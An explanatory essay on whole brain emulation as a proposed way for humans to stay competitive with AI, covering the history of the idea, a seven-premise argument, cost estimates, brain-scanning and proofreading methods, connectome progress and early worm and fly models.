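# Whole brain emulation and human competition with AI

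## Why copying human brains is proposed as an answer to AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind on a computer. Engineers would scan the structure of one particular brain in fine detail and build a software model that, on suitable hardware, behaved in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has done this for a human or a mouse. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the technology.

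Neuroscientists would like a working model of the brain in which they can watch perception and memory arise, and clinicians would like to test treatments on one. Some people hope that AI with the brain's architecture would be easier to align with human values.

Another motive is competition with AI. If machines come to do everything people do, only faster and more cheaply, biological humans may have nothing to sell and little say in what happens next. A human mind on the same kind of hardware could run faster, copy itself and improve itself much as the machines do, which proponents think would let it keep up with them. Eon, a company that scans mouse brain tissue, uses the headline *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*.

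### What counts as an emulation

A simulation of a system gives the same outputs as the system, by whatever means. An emulation gives the same outputs because the same internal processes produce them, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, put the difference formally. Take a system whose state x changes from moment to moment by a rule f, under inputs I, and whose outputs O depend on its state by a rule g:

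x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f when the states of the two systems are paired one to one. An emulation therefore can't get its likeness to the first system from an output rule G added to a very different internal process.

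No model of a brain is likely to reproduce the original's behavior exactly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a copy that starts in a slightly different state will drift from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that, because brains are noisy anyway, it may be enough for the model's error to stay below the noise. Such an emulation would do something the original person might have done, though not exactly what that person would have done.

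Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but it will probably fail in situations unlike those in the diary, because a diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diarist never wrote down, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the actual memory trace or report that there was none. This matters for competition with AI because a chatbot that talks like a person may succeed without helping that person compete.

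The phrase "at some chosen level of detail" leaves open how much detail is enough, which nobody knows. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a list of minimum features that a model must have to count as an emulation, but they note that a model could have them all and still be a poor likeness.

Brain-computer interfaces differ from emulation in that they connect machines to a working biological brain, so the brain's speed limits remain. Mind Matters (2018) reported the neuroscientist Randal Koene's view that biological neurons will never react fast enough to follow events lasting microseconds, as machines can. Koene's route to emulation begins with prostheses for single parts of the brain, such as the hippocampus, which helps to form memories. The distinction between interfaces and emulation therefore becomes less clear if someone replaces one part after another until no biological brain remains.

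Purpose-built AI is AI that people design or train without copying it from a particular brain. Today's language models are the obvious case. The builders of an emulation would lean much less on a theory of how intelligence works. On Sandberg and Bostrom's account they need a database of the brain's small parts and the local rules by which those parts change one another's state, and the intelligent behaviour should follow whether or not anyone understands it. (They grant that some understanding is necessary in practice, if only to know which data to collect.)

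Partial emulation, a model of some brain circuits or learning rules, lies between the two. It would not reproduce a person, but AI developers could use it in purpose-built systems. That possibility is the main worry in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which argues that researchers would have to understand parts of the brain before they could emulate a whole one, and that AI companies would use whatever proved powerful.

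An emulation can be generic or personal. A generic emulation is a working model of a human-type brain, assembled from many brains, that is no particular person. A personal emulation keeps one individual's memories, character and abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom make this distinction in their ranked criteria for success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans learn. An "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and retains most of its memories and skills. They rank three further achievements above these: filling a human social role such as a job, having conscious experience of the same kind as the original, and being a continuation of the original person. They call these last criteria poorly understood and mostly set them aside. That was sensible for a technical document, but these criteria matter most to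 a person who hopes to survive into the age of AI by being scanned.

### Where the idea comes from

The argument from competition is older than most of the technology. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, written at Stanford's AI laboratory, Moravec (1978) called intelligent machines "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". He argued that even machines no cleverer than people would have the advantage, because they cost less to make and maintain, so the same resources could keep more of them working. They would also do better in space, where humans need heavy equipment to stay alive. Moravec also rejected stopping development, because a country that gave up automation would lose out to those that kept it, and if the whole species gave up progress, it would sooner or later meet a virus or an asteroid it could not handle.

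Moravec proposed moving the human mind into a computer after rejecting the alternatives. He argued that genetic engineering amounted to building robots out of protein, a poor material away from Earth, and that moving a human brain into a manufactured body would not make the brain more intelligent. In his thought experiment, a robot surgeon examines a clump of about 100 neurons in a conscious patient, writes a program that models the clump, and feeds the program the same inputs that the neurons receive. The patient uses a button to switch between the neurons and the program until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then removes the clump and goes on to the next, until the computer has replaced the whole brain.

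Moravec expected truly smart machines by 2010, a date that proved too early and that he based on a loose analogy with the pace of evolution, but his reason for wanting to copy brains did not depend on it. In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) complained that a long life would lose much of its point if one spent it listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He wanted people to participate fully. In his story, most of the competitive advantage comes from editing the mind after the operation, which itself yields only the same person on new hardware. The patient speeds up a thousandfold, gets bored, edits out the boredom, and then enlarges first short-term and then long-term memory.

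Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, took a different view in "If Uploads Come First", a 1994 Extropy article. He supposed that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest problems people ever face, so computers as powerful as a brain would arrive well before anyone knew how to program them to think. People could then copy a brain before they could design an AI. Hanson compared this to porting software, which means moving a program to a new machine without rewriting it. A programmer can do that without understanding the program, as long as he understands its language. Hanson spends most of the article working out what happens to wages and population once investors can pay for copies of good workers.

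People often cite Hanson in discussions of humans keeping up with AI. In his scenario, emulations compete with biological humans and with one another before human-level AI (purpose-built AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work) becomes available at competitive hardware cost. He expected the era of emulations to end at that point and declined to project much further, so his analysis covers little of the long-run contest with AI.

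Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It turned the idea of whole brain emulation into an engineering programme, with separate requirements for scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the result. The workshop deliberately avoided social and philosophical questions. Sandberg and Bostrom's reasons for interest in emulation include research, the economic effects of copyable brains, back-up copies of individuals and human enhancement. They mention AI as a technology that might overtake emulation.

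A more recent proposal sounds similar but has a different aim. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue, discusses running emulations of human researchers at high speed so that they can work out how to make AI safe in time. The emulations would serve a temporary purpose during a dangerous period. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes against such plans, largely because emulation would arrive too late and cost too much, but it explicitly leaves the role of emulations in the longer-term future outside its scope. A person could accept its entire argument about the transition and still think that humans should plan to live as emulations a century later.

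### What "competitive" means, and who is competing

An emulation could be competitive in the sense that it earns a wage, which only requires someone to pay more for its work than it costs to run. Even if AI did the same work for less, the emulation could still find customers who wanted a human, much as live pianists still find work though they cost far more than a recording.

A stricter test is whether emulations can produce at equal cost, meaning that an hour of an emulation's thinking costs the buyer no more than the equivalent from AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that somebody could probably train a specialised AI to do almost any cognitive task better and more cheaply than any human, emulated or otherwise, so any value emulations have must come from a specific need for a human. In that case, emulations would not match AI on cost, but they could still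 earn some wages.

The long-run proposal is mostly about keeping a share of wealth, population and decision-making that does not dwindle towards nothing. Moravec had this in mind when he wrote that the societies able to sustain the fastest expansion dominate sooner or later. Being productive does not guarantee such a share. In Extropy, Hanson imagines thieves who steal one copy of a person and secretly run millions more as slaves. Those emulations might work as cheaply as anything on the market, but they would earn nothing and decide nothing. A rich heir, by contrast, can have wealth and influence without working.

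It also matters which human is supposed to compete. For Moravec it was "you and I, personally". His own story does not quite fit this, because his travellers later merge and trade memories until each remembers mostly other people's experiences.

Copies of a few people could prosper while nearly everyone else did not. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost all jobs. He warned readers who did not want to be copied in large numbers that their descendants would become a shrinking, though perhaps rich, fraction of the population. If humans stay competitive only in the sense that copies of a few dozen people run the economy, most living humans may gain little from it.

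Or the competitor might be human values rather than any particular person or lineage. On this view, it is enough if the minds that hold power in the far future care about roughly what people care about now. This version is the easiest to satisfy and needs emulation least, because purpose-built AI with the right values would do just as well. Moravec half accepted this view in 1978. He thought a machine civilisation would carry along everything people consider important, and that this might not be so bad. He offered emulation as an alternative for those who did not care to be "upstaged by our creations".

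### The argument in seven premises

The numbered premises below are a reconstruction of the case, based on what these authors and later writers claim or assume. None of these authors presents it as a numbered argument.

1. A human brain can be scanned and run. The scan captures enough, and the resulting model works as a mind that can learn.
2. This happens while humans still hold a position worth defending, before AI has left them without wealth or influence.
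3. Emulations work at a cost near AI's.
4. The gains reach human beings in general, and do not all go to the owners of hardware or to a few much-copied individuals.
5. The minds stay human-like under long competition, even though they can edit themselves and rivals may press them to.
6. They are conscious, and they continue the people who were scanned.
7. Their lives are worth living and under their own control.

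If all seven premises hold, humans can keep a lasting place in a world of advanced AI through emulation. The first three concern whether emulations could compete, and the rest concern whether anyone should welcome it. How many premises a person needs depends on what that person wants to preserve. Someone who wants to survive personally needs all seven. Someone who cares about a lineage can drop the second half of premise 6, and someone who cares only about values can drop more, though the argument then depends almost entirely on premise 5.

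If, for illustration, each of the seven premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all seven being true would be only about 21%. This calculation can understate the argument's chances, because a defender may be able to make the case without a premise that fails. Premise 3 is the best candidate for that.

An emulation that owns enough does not have to work. Say that its capital is K, that the capital returns a fraction r each year, that its running cost (the hardware and energy for one hour of its subjective time) is c, and that it lives h such hours a year. It can support itself indefinitely as long as

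rK ≥ ch

and what AI charges for an hour of work appears nowhere in the condition. Hanson relied on the same reasoning for biological humans in an economy of emulations. Their wages would fall, but if they held shares in the firms that financed the copying, their income from capital could more than make up for it. Put AI in the place of his emulations, and emulations in the place of his biological humans, and the result is a weaker version of the argument that drops premise 3. Law could do the same job as property, for instance by reserving certain offices for human minds or by guaranteeing each emulation a ration of computing power.

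The weaker version also has problems. If an AI firm can earn more from a rack of chips than an emulation can, it will bid up the price of chips, and c will rise for everyone who has to live on them. Property rights may also be hard to enforce. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a review of Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, objects that emulations much cleverer than biological humans would find a way to take the humans' investment income. Emulations could lose their own income to cleverer AIs in the same way. Hanson gave a partial answer in 1994. He wrote that many groups could rob their neighbours but seldom do, because they live among them and because a society that robs one group may soon rob another. That seems fair for groups with similar abilities, such as short and tall people, but it is much harder to say whether it holds when abilities differ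 by a factor of a thousand.

A law strong enough to protect slow, expensive emulations from AI could presumably protect slow, expensive biological humans too, so nobody would need to have their brain sliced and scanned to be protected. Emulation could still offer back-up copies, a much longer life, and the chance to live in places where biological bodies do badly.

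## Scanning a whole human brain

The first half of premise 1 is that someone can scan a human brain in enough detail to build a model from it. The scan must at least yield a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Whether a connectome also reveals how the neurons behave is a separate and probably harder question. Researchers have completed several connectomes for worms and flies. The largest piece of human brain anyone has imaged at this level of detail is about one cubic millimetre, and a whole human brain is roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

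The parts of the brain that a scan must capture are very small. Zanichelli and colleagues give the width of a synapse as 200 to 800 nanometres and the gap between its two cells as 20 to 30 nanometres. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, and an axon can run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. To follow such fibres, researchers want voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. At 20 nanometres, a human brain comes to about 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels. A map of the Earth's surface would need about that many pixels if each pixel covered a square two millimetres wide.

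### Why the brain has to be dead

No instrument can image synapses throughout a living brain. Functional MRI covers the whole brain but averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate features closer together than about 250 nanometres, and tissue scatters light so strongly that they can image only about a millimetre deep. Electron microscopes resolve much finer detail, but electrons pass only through extremely thin slices, so the operator has to cut the tissue up or shave it away layer by layer.

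X-rays come closest to scanning brain tissue in fine detail without destroying it. They can image several cubic millimetres at a resolution close to 30 nanometres and leave the sample whole. The tissue still has to be dead, because researchers usually soak it in heavy metals to get enough contrast, and the radiation dose needed for fine detail is high enough to damage even a prepared sample.

A team therefore gets one attempt per person. If it learns afterwards that it failed to stain for an important molecule, or that one region came out distorted, it cannot go back to the original brain. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition concludes from this that a team would want to scan at least one complete mouse brain, and plausibly many, before scanning a human one.

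### From tissue to images

Laboratories first pump chemical fixatives through the brain as the animal dies, which holds the brain's structure in place. They then remove the brain and cut it into pieces that fit the equipment. Slabs about one millimetre thick work reliably, though clean cuts get harder as brains get bigger.

For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with osmium or another heavy metal that makes cell membranes visible. They cut each piece into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and photograph every section. At 30 nanometres, one millimetre of tissue makes about 33,000 sections, and a lost or torn section interrupts every fibre that passes through it. The fastest machines split their electron beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side.

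Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that its fine details are visible under a light microscope. Technicians soak a piece of brain in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, soften the tissue with chemicals, and add water. The gel swells evenly and pulls the molecules apart while keeping their arrangement. Repeating the process can enlarge tissue 16 to 24 times in each direction. A sixteenfold enlargement multiplies volume by about 4,000, so a whole human brain would become about five cubic metres of gel.

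The best evidence that this works for connectomes is LICONN, a method Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it traced neurons in mouse cortex and hippocampus about as accurately as the best electron microscopy. The table compares the two approaches using their figures, with the amount of tissue per year calculated from the speeds.

| | Electron microscopy (91 beams) | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
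|---|---|---|
| Detail | 10 nm voxels or finer, but depth depends on how thin the sections are | about 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth |
| Speed with 24-hour running | 100–200 million voxels per second | about 17 million voxels per second |
| Tissue per machine per year | about 3–6 mm³ | about 1.3 mm³ |
| Molecular information | very little | several chosen proteins in the same images |
| Equipment | $0.5–10 million for an advanced instrument | a standard light microscope |

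LICONN scans about a fifth as much brain per year as the electron microscope does at its upper speed. It captures voxels more than ten times more slowly, but each voxel covers more tissue. The comparison assumes a fairly cheap microscope for LICONN, which nobody had optimised for the job.

The stronger reason to prefer expansion for emulation is that it can show which proteins are present. An electron micrograph shows a synapse's location and size, but two synapses with different receptor proteins can look the same, and receptors help determine what a synapse does. In expanded tissue, antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes can mark chosen proteins. LICONN used them to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to find gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, which electron microscopy often misses. But expansion has a much shorter record. Nearly all existing connectomes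 came from electron microscopes, and nobody has tried expansion on anything close to the size of a human brain. At that scale, uneven swelling and differences between batches could spoil the result.

X-rays might eventually be faster than either. SYNAPSE, a consortium of about ten synchrotrons (particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays), has reached one cubic millimetre per minute. At that speed, scanning a human brain would take a little over two years. But the images have a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is enough to show cells and long fibres but too coarse for synapses. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) explores expanding the tissue first. If the tissue were enlarged tenfold in each dimension, a 300-nanometre voxel would cover 30 nanometres of the original brain. So far the experiment has produced enough contrast to reveal cell bodies. Tenfold enlargement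 would also multiply the volume by a thousand, so the scan would take more than 2,000 years at the same speed.

### Tracing and proofreading

Software then aligns the images and decides which voxels belong to which neuron. It makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join two neurons into one. Even very rare errors add up. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images at 20-nanometre spacing, so software with a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the axon at each image would lose it somewhere along that millimetre about 39% of the time.

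People correct these errors by hand, and their labour has cost far more than the microscopes. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) calls manual annotation the current bottleneck in scaling up electron-microscope connectomes. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread. A mouse neuron can take 40 hours, which costs about $400 at $10 an hour. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging a whole mouse brain and $7–21 billion for proofreading it.

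Google's PATHFINDER (2025) addresses the problem with better software. It generates many ways of joining fragments into neurons, then uses a second model, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, to check whether each result has the shape of a real neuron. An axon that suddenly doubles back or connects to a second cell body is probably a mistake. Its developers report that it lets proofreaders cover up to 84 times as much tissue per hour. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that this result comes from high-quality images and needs confirming on other data.

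An 84-fold gain would nearly solve the proofreading problem for a mouse brain. Schons gives PATHFINDER's rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If that is the amount one proofreader covers with its help, a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain needs about 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at $10 an hour. At the same rate and wage, a human brain needs about 18 billion hours, or nine million people working for a year, at a cost of about $180 billion. Proofreading therefore needs something like another hundredfold improvement before it stops dominating the budget for a human connectome.

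E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, makes neurons easier to tell apart. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes injecting a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 harmless marker proteins. Every neuron took up a random few of the viruses and produced the matching proteins, which filled the cell. The 18 proteins allow 2¹⁸ − 1, or 262,143, combinations, each of which works as a barcode. The team then expanded the tissue and stained it in seven rounds to read the barcodes.

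If two fragments carry the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, even when a damaged section separates them. In the pilot, barcodes let the software trace a neuron about eight times as far before making an error. This gain applies only to neurons that had taken up the markers, and only 80% of the cells had a unique barcode. E11 Bio (2024) had earlier predicted that its own methods would cut the cost of a whole-brain connectome at least a hundredfold, but the pilot covered only a hundredth of a cubic millimetre.

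Barcoding would be much harder in people. The viruses have to reach the neurons while the person is alive, since only living cells can make the proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one of the more promising viruses reaches 5–20% of brain cells when injected into the bloodstream. Having enough barcodes is a smaller problem, because two neurons with the same barcode are hard to tell apart mainly when they touch. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that with 25 proteins, about 10 million of the brain's roughly 80 billion neurons would have the same barcode as a neuron they synapse with, which compares well with the error rates of current methods.

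Software may be the first to deliver the remaining hundredfold improvement. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 expert proofreading decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains and trained one model on them. The model matches human accuracy on such decisions. This makes the improvement look attainable, but the paper still describes proofreading as the field's bottleneck, and accurate decisions are less useful if nobody has found the places that need them.

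### What researchers have mapped

The first connectome was that of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published it in 1986 after tracing every fibre by hand and combining images from several animals. The work cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Researchers have since completed about ten worm connectomes, and the cost for small animals has fallen to around $100 per neuron.

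A fruit fly has about 500 times as many neurons as the worm. A map of an adult female's brain, with 140,000 neurons, was finished in 2024. Google and the Janelia Research Campus presented the completed map of a male in September 2026 (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*). Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as a seamless map of the brain and nerve cord of one animal. The map contains over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to ilsoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more than 300 million connections. The two outlets probably count different things, since a pair of neurons often shares several synapses.

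The zebrafish larva will probably be the first vertebrate with a finished connectome. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025) presents images of a seven-day-old fish's brain, with 30 million synapses and chemical labels on more than 40,000 neurons. Harvard University has opened these data to outside proofreaders. In a second project, Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, researchers also recorded the fish's brain activity during behaviour before they sectioned it, so they can compare what each neuron did with how it was wired. That map covers about 140,000 neurons. The team planned to release a fairly complete draft by the end of July 2026, but proofreading was still under way and will take about 35 person-years in total, about half an hour per neuron.

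Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest, from the MICrONS project, is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* describes how the team showed films to the mouse while recording its neurons, then cut the tissue into 25,000 layers and gathered 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million gigabytes) of data. The software found 523 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 120,000 neurons in the block and report that people had fully proofread only about 1,700 of them.

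No whole-mouse connectome had appeared by 2026. In May of that year the Allen Institute, which helped lead MICrONS, still cited part of the visual cortex as its example of progress in the mouse. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

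The human sample came from the temporal cortex of a patient who had surgery for epilepsy, and Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the scan in 2024. The sample is one cubic millimetre of a brain's 1.2 million, or about 0.00008%. Zanichelli and colleagues give both 0.00007% and 0.000001%, but only the first can be right. The scan data took up 1.4 petabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in the sample. Correcting one neuron took an expert more than three and a half hours, and the original release included 104 proofread cells.

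The method has scaled well from 300 neurons to more than 100,000, though that took nearly 40 years. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Mapping the fly's brain showed that a complete map of a complex brain is possible, and nothing about human tissue seems to rule out the same procedure. It is unclear whether anyone could afford to repeat it at that scale.

### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

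LICONN images 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain in 6.5 hours. A year has about 8,766 hours, so one microscope running without pause could cover

8,766 ÷ 6.5 × 0.001 ≈ 1.3 mm³ per year

and a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take one microscope about 900,000 years. To finish in a year, a laboratory would need 900,000 microscopes. Faster light microscopes already collect voxels 56 times as quickly. If they could do this with LICONN's tissue at LICONN's level of detail, 16,000 would be enough. At present they can't, because their resolution is too coarse to trace every neuron. Electron microscopes fall in between. Twenty of the 91-beam machines would need about four years for a mouse brain, or 80 machine-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger and would take about 190,000.

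The data would be vast but probably manageable. A scan of a human brain at 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, while the world's digital storage totalled about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Compression methods already shrink such images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would leave around 20 exabytes (a fiftieth of a zettabyte). A one-year scan would produce about 600 terabits per second before compression and about 5 afterwards. The detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, already handle larger raw data flows by filtering them at the source.

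Estimates of the total cost differ by a factor of about 25. The memo on the AI transition puts it at roughly $4 billion, the price of 16,000 fast light microscopes at up to $250,000 each. Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. Both estimates assume automated proofreading.

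Most of the gap comes from the 56-fold speed-up. Without it, the memo's method needs 900,000 microscopes for a one-year scan, which would cost $270 billion at $300,000 each. A five-year scan would cost about $54 billion if the microscopes lasted that long. Both figures are of the same order of magnitude as Schons's. Schons assumes current equipment costs, while the memo assumes a machine that combines the best features of two existing ones.

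The two estimates also differ in what they include. The memo's $4 billion covers only the microscopes. Tissue processing would need another 1,000 to 2,000 workers for the year, storage could cost from $100 million to over $2 billion, and extra rounds of staining would multiply the imaging time. Schons takes the cost of a whole mouse project, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and multiplies it by a thousand. On the memo's assumptions, a mouse brain would need about seven microscopes for a year, which cost less than $2 million, so the estimates already differ for a mouse. Much of the cost of a first mouse project is presumably for working out how to do it. A human project would incur some of that cost again, but surely not a thousand times over.

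The memo's figure is best read as a minimum, and Schons's as a fair guess at what a scan would cost with present equipment. A government or a very large company could pay either amount, but ordinary people could not pay that much for a personal emulation. Even if the memo is right and the same microscopes scan a new brain every year for four years, each person's share of the equipment cost comes to about a billion dollars. This bears on premise 4, because a technology this expensive would copy very few people.

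### Preserving brains until scanning is possible

Someone who dies before then might have their brain preserved, which is the first step of the pipeline, and scanned later. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers can take as long as they need to slice, expand and image chemically fixed tissue, because they don't have to keep anything alive. Scanning could be delayed until microscopes are cheaper, software is better, and animal studies have provided evidence about which molecules to stain.

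Preserving a brain to scan later would only help if the fixing worked. Laboratories fix an animal's brain as they kill it, under controlled conditions, while most people die at unplanned times and often after a long illness. If the fixative arrives late or misses a region, the damage is permanent, and better microscopes in fifty years won't reverse it. Good preservation would therefore probably need a team at the bedside and, ideally, a death at a known time, which would raise legal problems in many places.

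A brain preserved without barcodes can't acquire them later, because its cells can no longer make the proteins. Anyone scanning it would have to trace its neurons by their shape and whatever molecules had survived. For people who hope to be preserved soon, software such as PATHFINDER therefore matters more than barcoding.

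## Turning a scan into a working mind

A scan records where every neuron and synapse was when the fixative reached the brain. To turn it into a running emulation, engineers also need a functional model, meaning the equations and parameters that describe how each neuron and synapse responds to signals and changes over time. Schons estimates that even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters, and that detailed models can have millions. The second half of premise 1 is that someone can set these parameters well enough to produce a mind that learns.

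### Four timescales

The fastest process is firing. A neuron adds up the signals arriving at its synapses and, if the total crosses a threshold, sends a pulse (a spike) down its axon, all within milliseconds. Neuroscientists have had good equations for this since the 1950s, but they still disagree about how much detail a whole-brain model needs. For example, separate branches of a neuron can process signals differently, so a model may need to divide each neuron into compartments instead of treating it as a single point.

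Short-term plasticity lasts up to a few seconds. A synapse that has just been active temporarily releases either more or less transmitter than usual, the transmitter being the chemical that carries the signal to the next cell. Modeling this takes only a few more parameters per synapse.

Long-term plasticity strengthens or weakens synapses over minutes to hours, and the change lasts long afterwards. In the best-known rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. Experimenters worked out such rules by stimulating cells in artificial patterns, often in slices of tissue, and nobody knows how well the rules hold for activity in a living brain. How a synapse behaves in an animal also depends on dopamine, hormones, sleep and which genes the cell has switched on.

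Over days to weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones, so the connectome itself goes out of date.

The slower the process, the less anyone knows about it. One reason is that scanning destroys the brain, so nobody can image every synapse of the same mouse on two different days. Another is that forming a memory seems to require different mechanisms from keeping one. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites evidence that blocking protein synthesis during or shortly after training disrupts a memory, while blocking it six or more days later has no effect on recall. A scan might therefore contain all of a person's memories but tell engineers little about how that person would form new ones.

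A model that covers only firing and short-term plasticity is a frozen emulation. It could hear a question and answer it, but it would forget the question once its neurons stopped sustaining the activity that held it. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides of the brain have a similar problem. They can hold a conversation but don't remember it an hour later, and few could keep a job, although they can still learn some manual skills with practice. A frozen emulation couldn't learn even those skills, and it wouldn't remember its colleagues from one day to the next or improve at its work.

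Language models also run with fixed weights, and companies use them for long tasks. But a language model works from a transcript of everything said so far, which can run to hundreds of thousands of words, and a brain has nothing comparable. A frozen emulation could keep notes, but it would have to reread them at human speed and would forget the first page while reading the fifth. It could be useful to an employer, who might restart it from the same state for each of many five-minute tasks, but it would be far from a person who can compete with AI.

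### What a minimal emulation must include

Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models along seven dimensions. At the level they label a minimal brain emulation, a model has:

- a complete connectome with verified synapses;
- roughly the whole body's nervous system;
- diverse cell types, possibly including cells that are not neurons;
- full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections;
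- neurons divided into compartments;
- several interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond);
- a time resolution of microseconds or faster.

This is a demanding minimum. Schons's own list is shorter: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model combines even these four.

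### The worm

Critics of emulation point out that biologists have had the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 and still can't emulate the worm. The most complete attempt is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues released in 2024. It models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel (the pores that let charge in and out of a cell). The neurons drive 96 muscles in a simulated body, and the body's movement through its surroundings changes what the neurons sense. The simulated worm moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. When Zhao's team removed the synapses or the neurons' branches, its forward movement got worse.

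The model's activity also resembles recordings from real worms, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the team adjusted the model's synapses until it reproduced the recorded activity. The team had electrical measurements for five representative neurons and assigned parameters to the rest by functional group.

Schons blames the slow progress on emulating the worm mainly on missing data. The best recordings cover about half its neurons for a few minutes. When the worm can move freely, they cover less than a third, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and the software loses track of the cells. Zanichelli and colleagues describe another project, in which Simeon's team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. By extrapolation, predicting about two minutes of activity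 would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Missing data could plausibly explain the failure to emulate the worm, so that failure doesn't show that emulation is impossible. But this offers little reassurance about emulating humans, whose neurons are far harder to record.

### The fly, and what "95% accuracy" measures

The best evidence that wiring alone can go a long way comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They modelled 127,400 neurons of a fruit fly's central brain, using the connectome and software predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

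dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T, dg/dt = −g/τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, which drifts back towards a resting value V_rest of −52 millivolts over a time T of 20 milliseconds. The input g fades over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells if the transmitter is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to be active at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. The team was free to adjust only the 0.275, since the other constants came from earlier work on flies.

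Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis when it feeds. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in one run out of 100, so the result depends on the real wiring. The model also predicted that Ir94e taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction, would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong. Nobody had tested either part of this prediction, and experiments on live flies confirmed both.

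People now often quote 95% accuracy for this model. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* reproduces an announcement that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", and Futurism repeats the number. The Nature paper reports an accuracy above 90%. The 95% seems to come from one of the paper's experiments, in which Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and noted whether flies lifted the proboscis. The model was right about 10 of the 11 types it predicted would cause this and 91 of the 95 it predicted would not, which is 101 out of 106, or 95%.

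The figure measures yes-or-no predictions about one movement of one body part. Since only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, answering "no" every time would have scored 92 out of 106, or 87%. The more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14.

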